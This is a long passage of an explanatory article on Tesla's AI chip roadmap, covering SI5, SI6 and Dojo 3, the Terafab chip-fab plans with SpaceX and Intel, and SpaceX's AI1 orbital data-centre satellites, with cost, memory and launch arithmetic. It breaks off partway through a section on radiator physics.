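Musk originally presented SI5 as a computer for cars. TeslaMagz reports a later list in which SI5 would make cars "almost perfect" and improve Optimus, while SI6 was mainly for Optimus and data centres. Tesla now puts Optimus and its training clusters ahead of cars for both chips.

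This makes the production dates easier to meet, because Tesla can start with far fewer SI5s than a new generation of cars would need. Its cars need nearly a million chips a quarter, whereas Optimus is not yet in mass production and a training cluster could use about 100,000 chips. But Musk predicted in April that SI5 could become "one of the most produced AI chips ever". For that, Tesla would have to sell robots in very large numbers or put the chip in cars after all.

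### Terafab's two sites

Musk launched Terafab on March 21, 2026, planning to make, package and test processors and memory in one complex in Austin, but the plan now has two sites.

Tesla broke ground on a research fab beside its Austin car factory in April. Musk put the cost at about $3 billion and the output at perhaps a few thousand wafers a month. Engineers there would be able to make a mask, print a chip, package it, test it and revise the design in the same building, without waiting for an outside foundry.

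The main plant would be in Grimes County, north-west of Houston, on the site of a former coal-fired power station. SpaceX and Tesla announced the location in August and said the first phase would cost about $16.8 billion. A county filing in May had put the initial phases at $55 billion and the whole project at up to $119 billion. SpaceX's tax agreement with the county requires at least $5 billion of investment by the end of 2030. A separate agreement with the state gives the construction period as December 2026 to the end of 2028.

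At the launch, Musk gave a target of 100,000 wafers a month at first and eventually a million. The larger figure is about 70% of TSMC's current output, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk announces ambitious $20B Terafab project to manufacture chips* (2026). He also said the plant would make 100 to 200 billion chips a year, which doesn't fit the wafer target if he meant chips like SI5:

12 million wafers × 130 chips ≈ 1.6 billion chips a year.

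Those wafers could yield 100 billion chips only if each chip were smaller than 9 square millimetres. Musk's other target, a terawatt of computing hardware a year, is more consistent with the number of wafers. If every chip worked and none of the wafers went to memory, they would yield 1.6 billion chips. Each chip would need to draw about 600 watts to reach a terawatt in total, which is within the range that 快科技 gives for SI5.

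### What Tesla, SpaceX and Intel have agreed

Intel joined the project on April 7, 2026. It is one of three companies that make chips at the 2-nanometre level, so it could supply the manufacturing experience that Tesla and SpaceX lack. Two weeks later, Musk said Terafab would use 14A, Intel's next process, which is 1.4-nanometre-class. He expected it to be fairly mature by the time the plant expanded.

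The arrangement was much looser than these announcements suggested. In May, SpaceX filed a registration statement, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. In it, SpaceX described Terafab as being in its "very early stages". SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework and still had to negotiate each project. They had not settled the financial terms or who would own the intellectual property, and neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in Terafab.

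The August announcement settled the location and approximate cost of the first phase, but apparently not those terms. Musk had said in April that Tesla would build the research fab and SpaceX the first phase of the main plant, and that both boards would have to approve any such arrangement.

SI6 is not part of the Terafab plan either, according to 快科技. Moving it from Samsung's process to Intel's would mean repeating the physical design. A later inference chip and the D3 chips that Musk wants for satellites are more natural candidates for Terafab.

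### The case for Terafab and the doubts

Musk's main argument is that his suppliers won't expand fast enough. He thanked Samsung, TSMC and the memory maker Micron at the launch, but said "there's a maximum rate at which they're comfortable expanding". He estimated that the whole industry produces about 20 gigawatts of AI computing hardware a year, and that this is 2% of what his companies will eventually need.

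A Samsung foundry executive also said in October 2026 that advanced production was not expanding fast enough to meet demand, as Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics says it has sites for 11 semiconductor fabs in US*. According to an investor cited by EconoTimes, Samsung turned down an offer from Musk to help pay for new facilities. If that is right, Tesla can't always get a supplier to expand faster by offering money.

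The 2% figure is a weaker argument because it depends on how much of his plans Musk carries out. He wants 80% of Terafab's output to go to satellites, so cars and robots alone would need far less. The foundries are also expanding, so the shortage could ease before Terafab produces much. Besides Samsung's second Taylor plant, TSMC is considering a $22.6 billion factory near College Station, Texas, for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips, according to 권.

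Much of the doubt concerns cost and time. Electrek estimates that a 2-nanometre fab producing 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion and takes about 38 months to build in the United States. At that rate, the $16.8 billion first phase would pay for capacity of about 30,000 wafers a month, less than a third of the initial target. The full target of 100,000 would cost $56 billion, close to the county filing's figure for the initial phases. A million a month would cost $560 billion, nearly five times the filing's upper figure for the whole project.

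If construction starts in December 2026 and takes 38 months, it would end in early 2030, more than a year after the construction period in the state agreement. Terafab would then need more time to reach a good yield. Even Samsung, which has made chips for decades, needed more than four years to get Taylor to its first trial runs.

Electrek also compares Terafab with Tesla's attempt to make its own battery cells. In 2020 Musk promised that Tesla would make 3 terawatt-hours of batteries a year by 2030. Electrek estimates that Tesla had reached about 2% of its original volume goal by March 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned in November 2025 that matching TSMC would be extremely hard. Nvidia would lose business if Tesla succeeded, but it depends on TSMC for its own chips, so it knows the difficulty well.

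Intel's arrival, two weeks after Electrek's article, partly addresses the objection about experience. If Terafab used Intel's process and engineers, it would be a very large and expensive fab running technology someone else developed. Otherwise, Tesla and SpaceX would have to develop a leading-edge process themselves or find another partner.

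## What is Dojo 3, and why did Tesla drop Dojo and bring it back?

Dojo 3, or D3, is Tesla's planned third-generation training chip, and the name also covers the system Tesla would build from it. Tesla hasn't published a speed, memory size or date for it. Musk shut Dojo down in August 2025 because he wanted a single chip design for cars, robots and data centres. He restarted it in January 2026, when the SI5 design was nearly finished. On the roadmap, D3 looks much more like Nvidia's processors than the first Dojo did, mainly because it has large, fast memory beside the processor.

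### From one core to an ExaPOD

Tesla built the first Dojo by repeating one small processor about a million times. Talpes, Williams and Das Sarma, in *The Microarchitecture of Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer*, described this processor, or core, at an engineering conference in 2022. Each core has 1.25 MB of SRAM and its own connection to its neighbours. Its matrix circuits do 8 × 8 × 4 multiplications and as many additions on every tick of a 2-gigahertz clock:

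8 × 8 × 4 × 2 × 2 billion ≈ 1.02 trillion operations per second.

The D1 chip has 354 usable cores, which give it 362 TFLOPS in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format common in training. *The Microarchitecture of DOJO, Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer* (Talpes, Sarma and colleagues, 2023) gives the same figure. Some descriptions of Dojo give 376 TFLOPS, but that doesn't fit the number of cores. In the more precise 32-bit format, D1 reaches only 22 TFLOPS.

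Tesla tested each D1 first, so that one bad chip would not ruin a tile, then mounted 25 of them on a wafer-sized carrier to make a "training tile" about 20 centimetres across. Another 40 small dies handle the links to other tiles. Data travels sideways across the tile, while power and cooling reach the chips from above and below. Six tiles make a tray, two trays fill a cabinet, and ten cabinets make an ExaPOD.

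| Unit | Built from | Cores | Speed at BF16 | SRAM | Tile power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 chip | 354 cores | 354 | 362 TFLOPS | 440 MB | |
| Tile | 25 D1 chips | 8,850 | 9 petaFLOPS | 11 GB | 15 kW |
| Tray | 6 tiles | 53,100 | 54 petaFLOPS | 66 GB | 90 kW |
| ExaPOD | 20 trays | 1,062,000 | 1,086 petaFLOPS | 1.3 TB | 1.8 MW |

### Why the designers relied on SRAM and a fast mesh

Dojo's designers wanted it to stay efficient as they added more chips. Ordinary processors have hardware that keeps every core's copy of the data consistent, and tables that translate a program's memory addresses into physical locations. According to Not Tesla App's *A look at Tesla's Dojo supercomputer shared at Hot Chips 34*, Emil Talpes told the conference that such mechanisms "do not scale very well". Tesla mostly left them out, so Dojo's software has to control where data is stored and when it moves.

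The cores form a mesh, a grid in which each core passes data directly to its neighbours. A packet moves one core per clock cycle and takes about 100 nanoseconds to cross from one D1 to the next. Each edge of a D1 carries 2 TB a second.

SRAM can feed the arithmetic circuits very quickly. Each core reads up to 400 GB a second from its own SRAM, or about 142 TB a second across a whole D1. That is 42 times the bandwidth of the HBM on Nvidia's H100, although the H100 also has some SRAM.

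*Super-Compute System Scaling for ML Training*, by Chang, Kurian and colleagues, explained how Tesla meant to fit a network into so little memory. The system keeps one copy of the weights and divides it among the tiles. Just before a layer runs, the tiles send each other the parts they lack. Each tile then processes its own share of the training examples and discards the weights it received, while the next layer's weights are arriving. For some layers it is better to keep the weights divided during the computation too, so each tile computes part of every answer and the tiles add the parts together. This copying would be far too slow without very fast links.

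### What the choice cost in memory

Training needs much more memory than running the finished network. A standard recipe, called mixed-precision training, takes about 16 bytes for each parameter (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights). Two bytes hold the parameter itself, two hold its latest correction, four hold a more precise copy, and eight hold two running averages that help set the size of the next adjustment. The 11 GB of SRAM on a tile can therefore hold the training state of about 0.7 billion parameters:

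11 billion bytes ÷ 16 ≈ 0.69 billion.

A language model with 70 billion parameters would need

70 billion × 16 ÷ 11 billion ≈ 102 tiles,

or 85% of an ExaPOD. This doesn't include activations, the intermediate results that the system has to keep until it has worked out the corrections. Four of Nvidia's Rubin processors, with 288 GB of HBM each, could hold the same state.

The comparison is a little unfair to Dojo, because 102 tiles also have about as much BF16 computing power as 930 H100s. Companies often train models of this size on a thousand or more processors, so a developer who wanted that much speed might not mind the minimum. The minimum would be a bigger nuisance for someone who wanted to try a large model on a small part of the machine.

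Dojo also had slower memory at the edges of its trays. Tesla attached 20 interface cards to each tray, each with 32 GB of HBM and a memory bandwidth of 800 GB a second. An ExaPOD therefore had about 13 TB of HBM, ten times as much as its SRAM, and the cards on two trays could hold the 70-billion-parameter model's state.

Getting data to the cores fast enough is difficult. A tray can do 54 petaFLOPS but reads only 16 TB a second from its cards, so to stay busy it has to do about 3,400 operations for every byte it reads, compared with about 300 for an H100. Software written for Dojo therefore had to reuse data in SRAM more than ten times as much as software for an H100, or leave much of the machine idle.

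Tesla at first couldn't move data fast enough to keep its D1 chips busy. D1 has no direct connection to outside memory, as Byrne pointed out in *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training*. xpu.pub's *Tesla Dojo Loses Mojo* reports that the chips in an early version without interface cards were only 4% utilised. The cards fixed this without a redesign of D1, but Tesla had to design another custom chip for them.

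Video adds to the work because ordinary processors have to decode and prepare the clips before training. Chang and his colleagues showed one model that needed several times what a single host computer could supply. To meet such demand, Tesla let Dojo use additional computers over a network.

In August 2021, days after Tesla unveiled the chip, SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive* had warned that 1.25 MB of memory was far too little for a core that fast, at least for models with trillions of parameters. It also criticised the expensive packaging and said Tesla had not solved the software problem.

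Tesla wasn't planning to train models of that size. Fortune (2023) reported that Dojo was optimised for video rather than for large language models, and a driving network has to fit on a car's computer. But those computers have been getting more memory. If a network filled all 16 GB of one SI4 chip at one byte per parameter, its training state would need 24 tiles. A network that filled SI5's 96 GB would need 140 tiles, more than an ExaPOD. Real networks will be smaller, since the memory also has to hold camera images and activations, but Tesla's plans were clearly outgrowing Dojo's SRAM.

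### From the announcement to the second generation

Musk first mentioned Dojo at a Tesla event on April 22, 2019, according to *Tesla's Dojo, a timeline*. Tesla presented the D1 chip in August 2021 and planned to have a full system in 2022. By September 2022 it had finished one cabinet, and it said a test had drawn 2.3 megawatts and tripped a substation in San Jose, California. Production began in July 2023, about a year late. SemiAnalysis wrote at the time that the chip had had problems with everything from the silicon design to the power supply.

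Tesla then set much larger targets. Byrne reports that the company expected to have 13,000 petaFLOPS of Dojo running by the end of 2023 and 100,000 by the end of 2024, and to spend more than $1 billion on it. The 2024 target would have required about 276,000 D1 chips, compared with 3,000 in the original ExaPOD.

Dojo seems to have fallen far short of its 2024 target. In mid-2024, 3DTested's *Elon Musk reveals photos of Dojo D1 Supercomputer cluster* put the cluster at roughly 8,000 H100s, while Byrne had equated the target with more than 25,000. Musk still promised to double down on Dojo because Nvidia's chips were so expensive, though he had called the project a long shot in January. xpu.pub later described the first generation's deployments as small.

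Reports about the second-generation Dojo chip conflict. Evertiq wrote in 2024 that TSMC had begun producing a "next-generation" Dojo chip and that a third would follow in 2027. But Clarke's report on the same TSMC event, *Tesla's Dojo 'training tile' in production at TSMC*, identified the product as the first-generation tile of 25 D1s. xpu.pub's account is more plausible. It says the second-generation chip entered production about a month before Tesla cancelled the project, so Tesla probably never deployed it at any scale.

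### Why Musk shut Dojo down

Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg first reported on August 7, 2025, that Musk had ordered Dojo shut down and that Pete Bannon, who ran it, was leaving (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Disbands Dojo Supercomputer Team, Unwinding Key AI Effort*, 2025). About 20 people had recently left the team for a start-up called DensityAI, and Tesla was moving the rest to other computing projects. Tesla also planned to rely more on Nvidia and AMD for computing power, according to Reuters' *Tesla disbands Dojo supercomputer team, Bloomberg News reports* (2025).

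EVMagz names DensityAI's founders as Ganesh Venkataramanan, the former head of Dojo, and the engineers Bill Chang and Ben Floering. Chang was one of the engineers who presented Dojo in 2022. DensityAI was also developing chips and software for AI data centres.

Musk confirmed the shutdown on X, writing that "all paths converged to AI6" (the chip now called SI6), which made the second Dojo "an evolutionary dead end". A board carrying many SI6 chips could do the training instead, and he suggested that this would arguably be Dojo 3. He had already told investors in July that a shared design seemed "intuitively the sensible way to go", as quoted by Shilov in *Tesla scraps custom Dojo wafer-level processor initiative, dismantles team*.

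The economics support Musk's explanation. SemiAnalysis noted in 2021 that 3,000 chips were far too few to spread the cost of designing D1, though it thought the expense could still pay off if Dojo brought self-driving cars forward by even six months. SI6 is meant for products Tesla hopes to sell in the millions, and Samsung had just signed the contract to make it. The departures may also have mattered, since losing 20 specialists would make any custom chip harder to finish, but Musk's July remark shows he was considering a shared design before the news of the shutdown.

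The change was also expensive. *Tesla's record sales quarter barely boosted profit* reported restructuring charges of nearly $240 million for the third quarter of 2025 and suggested they might relate to Dojo. VectorShift's summary of Tesla's earnings call links the restructuring to the "convergence" of the company's AI chip designs, so the charges probably did relate to Dojo.

### Why he brought it back

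Tesla resumed work on Dojo 3 in January 2026. Musk said it could do so because the SI5 design was in good shape, and he confirmed in April that work was under way.

His explanation explains the timing better than the change of mind. Finishing SI5 would free engineers, but it would not make a separate training chip more useful than it was in August. One possible reason for the change is the plan to put D3 in satellites, which could require far more chips than Tesla's own training clusters would.

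Another is that a board of SI6 chips might not be good enough at training. Eight SI6s with 144 GB each could hold the state of the 70-billion-parameter model, so memory capacity isn't the main obstacle. Their low-power memory is slower than HBM, but this slows training less than it slows a chatbot with a single user, because training reuses each weight for many examples. The links between chips may be a bigger problem, since a robot needs only one or two chips and links fast enough for thousands would be wasted on it.

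Tesla may not have given up on a shared design altogether. If D3 consists of several small dies, Tesla could use the same processor die in D3 and a later inference chip, and change only the memory and links around it. That would fit Musk's 2025 argument well, but Tesla hasn't said it plans to do this.

### Chiplets, 2.5D and 3D packaging

The roadmap describes D3 as a set of chiplets with stacked HBM, joined by 2.5D and 3D packaging. Chiplets help mainly with yield, since a small die is less likely than a large one to contain a defect. A manufacturer can test small dies, discard the bad ones and combine the good ones to work like one large die. It can also make each kind of die on the process that suits it, for example a costly new process for arithmetic and a cheaper one for the outside links. The drawback is that moving data between dies takes more time and energy than moving it within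 one.

In 2.5D packaging, the shared base is often an interposer, a thin piece of silicon under all the dies. Its size limits how much fits in one package. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Day Supercomputer Chip Teaser* gave TSMC's limit in 2021 as three times the area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, or about 2,570 square millimetres. The 25 D1s on a tile cover 16,125 square millimetres, over six times as much, so Tesla needed a technology that joins chips across a whole wafer. The limit has risen since, but a D3 package will probably still hold less silicon than a Dojo tile, so more of the traffic between chips would have to leave the package.

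In 3D packaging, vertical wires pass through the silicon to connect the stacked dies. These wires are extremely short, so they save energy and can carry a lot of data. But heat is harder to remove, because it has to escape from the buried dies through the others.

It is unclear how much 3D packaging D3 will have. HBM is a stack of memory dies, so the roadmap's "3D" may refer only to the memory. Tesla could also stack SRAM or processor dies, which would be much more ambitious.

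### What HBM gains and gives up

D3's move to HBM is less of a break with the first Dojo than coverage of the roadmap suggests, since an ExaPOD already had far more HBM than SRAM. The first Dojo's HBM was on interface cards, and data from them had to enter at the edge of a tray and cross the mesh, sometimes through several tiles. D3 puts HBM in the same package as the processor, so each processor has its own large memory a few millimetres away.

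This should make D3 easier to use. A developer could train a medium-sized model on a handful of chips and add more only to speed up training. The software would also have less work to do in dividing the network into tiny pieces and moving them at exactly the right moment.

In exchange, Tesla gives up some speed and energy efficiency whenever the data would have fitted in SRAM, because reading from HBM takes longer and uses more energy per byte. D3 will almost certainly have some SRAM too, but probably less per unit of arithmetic than D1. Tesla would also have to compete with Nvidia and others for HBM, and a version for orbit would need memory that can tolerate radiation.

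### How close D3 comes to Nvidia's and Google's chips

D3's packaging closely follows Nvidia's. Nvidia has put HBM beside its data-centre processors since 2016, and its Rubin already combines two processor dies with HBM in one package. When Tesla cancelled Dojo, xpu.pub guessed that a third version would have been cleaner and more conventional than the first, and the roadmap fits that guess.

A company can use both HBM and a mesh, as Google did with its training chips. A presentation by the Google engineer Norm Jouppi describes 256 TPUv2s, an early training chip, connected in a torus, which is a mesh whose opposite edges connect to each other. The next version doubled the HBM capacity and quadrupled the number of chips. But Google's links carried much less data than Dojo's. Each TPUv2 had 2.56 trillion bits a second of link bandwidth, and the D1's 576 links carry about 25 times as much, at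 the 112 billion bits a second each that SemiAnalysis reported.

Coverage of the roadmap doesn't describe how D3 packages would connect to each other. If Tesla keeps direct links between neighbours, the full system would resemble Google's. Nvidia instead connects its processors through switches, so any processor can reach any other in the group at full speed.

The more conventional D3 is, the less Tesla can count on an unusual design to beat Nvidia. Tesla's advantage would have to come from a lower price, a more secure supply or a closer match to its own software. xpu.pub argued that Tesla could have beaten off-the-shelf processors on performance per watt and per dollar if it had built Dojo only for driver assistance. Tesla also wanted to use Dojo for robots and other AI, which made beating them harder.

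### Who may make and package it

TSMC made D1 and assembled the tiles, but Tesla may use other companies for D3. *Intel wins Tesla Dojo 3 packaging contract in dual-supplier strategy* reported that Samsung would make the chips and Intel would package and test them. Intel would use EMIB, a 2.5D packaging method that places small silicon bridges only where two dies meet, instead of a full interposer under all of them. Bridges use much less silicon and make large packages easier to build.

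The method fits the roadmap, but the report appears to date from around August 2025, before Tesla restarted Dojo, so the arrangement may have changed. Basenor's *Tesla Dojo 3 Chip Discussions Begin* later named the same two companies and added that Samsung would use its 2-nanometre process in Texas. Basenor is a vendor's blog and cites only "background research" as its source, so it may have repeated the earlier story.

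Terafab is the other candidate, at least for chips meant for satellites. Musk said in October 2026 that the factory was aiming for volume production in 2028, a schedule he called "very aggressive" (Reuters, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*, 2026). If Tesla wants D3 before then, it will almost certainly have to buy the first chips from an existing foundry.

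## Is Dojo 3 really going to space, and on what spacecraft?

Musk said in January 2026, and again when he launched Terafab in March, that he wants to put Dojo 3 in satellites. But neither Tesla nor SpaceX seems to have announced a spacecraft that will carry it. The most likely candidate is a later version of AI1, a SpaceX satellite with room for about one rack of AI processors from any supplier. AI1 will use Nvidia's chips at first, and it doesn't seem to have flown as of early December 2026.

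### The word "space" on the roadmap

Tom's Hardware's headline, "Dojo 3 headed to space", is based at least partly on one roadmap line that apparently listed D3's design aims as "space, training and scalability", or something close to it. ServerNews translated "space" as floor area, but it also expected D3 to work in orbit and said at least some versions would have radiation protection. 快科技 describes D3's chiplets and memory but doesn't mention space.

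"Space" on the slide more likely means outer space than floor area. Musk had been calling Dojo 3 a space chip since January, and an engineer who meant floor area would probably write "density" or "footprint". Floor area is still a possible meaning, because it costs money in a data centre and putting several dies in one package saves some of it. One word on a slide of unknown origin is weak evidence, and Musk's own statements are much stronger.

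### What Musk has said about Dojo 3 and satellites

In mid-January 2026, Musk wrote that "AI7/Dojo3 will be space-based AI compute", as quoted in Tesla North's *Elon Musk: Tesla's Next AI Chips Are Heading Into Orbit* (2026). He also invited engineers to apply to work on Dojo 3 at Tesla, promising "the highest volume chips in the world", according to Teslarati.

About two weeks later he wrote that SI5 and SI6 would be "fine for space at the low GW/year scale", while "AI7/Dojo3" was for more than 10 gigawatts a year and "AI8/Dojo4" for more than 100. Tesla North's *Tesla’s Next AI Chips Are Being Built for Space, Musk Says* (2026) reports these figures, which presumably refer to the power draw of all the AI hardware launched in a year.

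Musk doesn't seem to have explained why the dividing line is somewhere below 10 gigawatts. Design cost is a plausible reason. A chip made for cars and robots will work less well in orbit than one designed for space, but a few thousand satellites may not justify the cost of a separate design. With tens of thousands of satellites a year, a small saving on each would cover that cost.

The numbers also explain the "highest volume" claim. Ten gigawatts is about 87 times the power of Cortex 2, the larger of Tesla's two training clusters, so Tesla could never use that many chips itself. If each D3 drew a kilowatt, 10 gigawatts would take 10 million chips a year, compared with about 4 million for Tesla's cars at current sales. Phone processors sell in far larger numbers, so the claim can be true only of AI chips, and only if satellites are the main market.

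At the Terafab launch on March 21, Musk named D3 as a chip for satellites. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin* reports that the satellite chip would have a separate facility from the car and robot chips.

All of this is good evidence of what Musk intends, but he has changed his mind about Dojo before, including about what Dojo 3 would be.

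### Is it one chip or a family?

"Dojo 3" has meant at least three things in 15 months: the board of SI6s that Musk suggested when he shut Dojo down; a satellite chip; and, on the roadmap, a training processor with chiplets and HBM. The satellite chip and the training processor could easily be the same design. Tesla called the first Dojo chip D1, so D3 is the natural name for a third, and a design aim of "space, training and scalability" would cover both uses.

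Musk's phrase "AI7/Dojo3" is ambiguous. The slash could mean that one chip has two names, which would explain why the roadmap has a D3 but apparently no SI7. But AI7 could also be a separate inference chip of the same generation as Dojo 3, since Musk used a slash to join two different chips when he wrote "AI5/AI6" in the same series of posts.

A family of related chips fits the evidence best. ServerNews's remark about radiation protection in some versions implies that others would stay on the ground. Tom's Hardware also interpreted Musk's July 2025 idea of a shared design for SI6 and Dojo 3 as a shared instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. Chips with the same instruction set can run much of the same software even if their circuits, memory and packaging differ. Tesla could then write its software once and build one version of the chip for satellites and another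 for buildings.

A ground version is less certain. TechSpot's *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown, pivots to "space-based AI compute"* concluded in January that Dojo 3 would not focus on training self-driving models on Earth. That goes further than Musk's posts, which said the chip would be used in space but did not rule out other uses. The roadmap still lists it as a training chip. Basenor, relaying a post on X, describes Dojo 3 as both Tesla's first supercomputer without outside processors and a project for space. The word "supercomputer" is weak evidence for a ground installation.

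Tesla does seem to want its own data-centre hardware. In June, Kuo (2026) reported in *Tesla files Megapod trademark in modular AI data center push* that Tesla had applied to register the name "Megapod" for a modular unit that combines servers, AI processors, networking, power distribution and cooling. The application is "intent-to-use", so Tesla only had to declare that it genuinely planned to use the name. It also covers a type of product rather than a chip, so Tesla could fill a Megapod with SI6s or Nvidia's processors. Musk has already promised SI6 to Tesla's training clusters, so a ground version of D3 would have to be clearly better at training than a board of SI6s to be worth making.

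### AI1, a rack with wings

SpaceX presented AI1 on June 8, 2026, in a 30-minute video with Musk. It is the first-generation satellite for Starmind, SpaceX's planned constellation of orbital data centres. Despite its name, AI1 is unrelated to Tesla's numbered chips.

With its solar arrays open, the satellite is 70 metres (about 230 feet) across, slightly wider than a Boeing 747-8, and 20 metres tall. SpaceX's project web page, *STARMIND*, lists an average computing load of 120 kilowatts and a peak of 150. Musk compared this to one rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 processors, which draws about 140 kilowatts. At its average load, AI1 could power about 62 of those processors.

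SpaceX also gives the satellite's efficiency as 70 kilowatts per ton, which implies a weight of about two tons. That weight covers the solar panels, radiators, shielding, thrusters and computers.

AI1 will fly at about 600 kilometres in a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes over each part of the Earth at the same local time every day. If SpaceX places the orbit along the line between day and night, its solar panels will be in sunlight almost all the time. The satellite will run an AI model on board and send the results by laser to Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, which will relay them to the ground.

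The computing section is interchangeable, and SpaceX calls itself "AI chip vendor agnostic". Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* connects this with a warning in the company's registration statement that it can't currently secure enough chips. A satellite designed around D3 alone would have had to wait for D3. The article also notes that the video came three days before SpaceX priced its public share offering. SpaceX had an obvious reason to make the project sound advanced then, so the specifications are best read as design targets.

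### Could a satellite train a model?

SpaceX describes Starmind as satellites that run models and return the results. This is inference, which doesn't fit well with D3's role as a training chip.

Training a large model takes many closely linked racks, and AI1 has only one. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter for each token of text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

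6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Sixty-two GB300 processors can do roughly 3.1 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations a second at peak. If they ran at 40% of that rate, the job would take about 590 days.

Spreading the work over many satellites would shorten it, but the links between them are much slower than those in a training cluster. Starlink's laser links carry up to about 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second. One edge of a D1 chip carried 2 terabytes a second, 80 times as much. SpaceX may fit AI1 with faster lasers, and engineers can design training to communicate less often, but a group of satellites would still be a poor substitute for a building full of connected racks.

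Some training work suits separate satellites much better. In reinforcement learning, satellites could run the model, score its outputs and send back only the results, while a cluster on the ground adjusted the weights. Musk seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that the chips would "work for a majority of training workload too". If so, a D3 in orbit would spend nearly all its time on inference, and training features such as very fast links between chips would matter most within a single satellite.

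### Which chips would fly first

TechSpot cites SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, as saying that the first orbital data centres will use Nvidia chips. SpaceX plans to use radiation-hardened chips from Terafab later.

Other Tesla chips could also reach space before D3. Musk's remark that SI5 and SI6 are "fine for space" applies at the scale at which Starmind would start, and in June IT之家 listed space data centres among the planned uses of SI6. At 250 to 800 watts each, 150 to 480 SI5s would use up AI1's average load, before allowing for networking. SI5 should be in volume production well before D3, though Tesla has already promised the early chips to Optimus and its own clusters.

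Terafab would come too late for the first satellites. Tesla told shareholders on December 3 that it still aimed for volume production there in late 2028, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). SpaceX hopes to start deploying AI1 a year earlier. D3 probably won't reach orbit in large numbers before 2029 unless Samsung or another foundry makes it first.

### Gigasat and the million satellites

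SpaceX is building a factory called Gigasat in Bastrop, near Austin, to make the satellites. Its web page promises "thousands of AI satellites starting as soon as late 2027", and the target is a rate of 1 gigawatt a year. At AI1's average load, that means

1 gigawatt ÷ 120 kilowatts ≈ 8,300 satellites a year,

or 23 a day. Starlink, with more than 10,000 satellites in orbit, shows that SpaceX can build and launch in large numbers. AI1 is a much bigger machine with far more power to handle, though SpaceX says it is simpler than a Starlink satellite.

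Notebookcheck reported that AI1 is so large that it needs Starship, SpaceX's reusable rocket. The table shows how many satellites and launches Musk's figures would require if every satellite is a two-ton AI1 and each Starship can carry 100 tons, with room for all 50 satellites.

| AI hardware launched each year | Chips | AI1 satellites a year | Starship launches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW (Gigasat's target) | Nvidia at first; SI5 or SI6 possible | 8,300 | 170 |
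| 10 GW | "AI7" or Dojo 3 | 83,000 | 1,700 |
| 100 GW | "AI8" or Dojo 4 | 830,000 | 17,000 |

Later satellites will presumably do more per ton, which would reduce the number of launches. But even if they did twice as much per ton, reaching the scale Musk says Dojo 3 is meant for would take more than two Starship launches a day. SpaceX names mass to orbit as one of the main constraints on the project.

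In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million orbital data centres. The FCC opened the application to public comment in February, but it is unclear whether it has since ruled. A million AI1s would draw 120 gigawatts and power tens of millions of processors, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026).

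Even with a licence, SpaceX would need 120 years to launch a million satellites at Gigasat's target rate. The FCC normally requires an operator to launch half its satellites within six years of approval. At that rate, SpaceX would have launched about 50,000 by then, a tenth of the required number, so it would need a waiver or a far bigger factory.

There seem to be no reports of an AI1 launch or an orbital test of any Tesla chip as of early December 2026. There is no formal delay either, because the late-2027 date has not arrived. SpaceX said "as soon as" late 2027, which is the earliest possible start rather than a commitment.

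### Who would own D3, and who would pay for it?

Tesla is designing D3 and hiring the engineers. SpaceX would own the satellites, since it is applying to launch them, and would sell or use the computing power. Neither company seems to have said who would own the chip design, what SpaceX would pay for it, or which of them would order the chips from a foundry.

SpaceX says on its web page that it plans to produce advanced AI chips "in its new fab facility, a joint project with Tesla". That makes SpaceX sound like the manufacturer, but as of May the two companies had not settled Terafab's terms. Tesla could sell SpaceX finished chips, much as it sells batteries to xAI. Tesla could also license the design for a fee per chip, or SpaceX could pay for part of the development and own a share of the result.

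The choice matters to Tesla's shareholders because Musk runs both companies and a low price would move money from Tesla to SpaceX. Tesla would recover almost none of it through its stake in SpaceX, which cost $2 billion, about 0.1% of the $1.75 trillion at which SpaceX aimed to list its shares in June. If SpaceX got its D3s for $1 billion less than they were worth, Tesla would recover about $1 million. Even if Tesla's true share were several times larger, it would recover only a few million.

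Some of the terms should eventually become public. Tesla is listed on Nasdaq, whose rules require independent directors to review such deals for conflicts of interest. US securities rules also require a company to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which one of its executives has a material interest. Tesla would therefore have to disclose a large sale of D3 chips or designs to SpaceX in its filings, though perhaps not the price per chip.

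The users would be SpaceX's own AI business and outside customers. Tom's Hardware reported in June that SpaceX had signed a computing deal with Google worth $920 million a month. SpaceX has to supply at least the early part of that computing from the ground because no AI1 is in orbit, so the contract doesn't prove demand for computing in space. Tesla could also rent capacity for its own training, but it has given no sign that it plans to.

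A merger would remove most of these questions, because the same shareholders would pay for the chip and collect the income from the satellites. Robyn Denholm, Tesla's chair, who leads the special committee handling the talks, told the December meeting that they were making progress but had produced no agreement and might not produce one. CNBC's sources expected a deal by Christmas, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). That is harder than winning a majority of the votes cast, because shares that aren't voted count against the deal.

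## What would Dojo 3 have to withstand in orbit?

D3 would have to shed its heat without air, keep working while fast particles pass through it, and last for years without repair. A hot radiator about the size of a badminton court could shed the heat from AI1's average computing load. Google's tests suggest that an ordinary data-centre chip can survive five years of radiation in a low orbit. Getting correct results from thousands of chips working together looks much harder, so D3 would suit inference in orbit better than training.

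### How big a radiator AI1 needs

On Earth, air or water carries heat away from a chip. A satellite has neither around it, so it can lose heat only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light. The power a surface radiates is

P = εσAT⁴,

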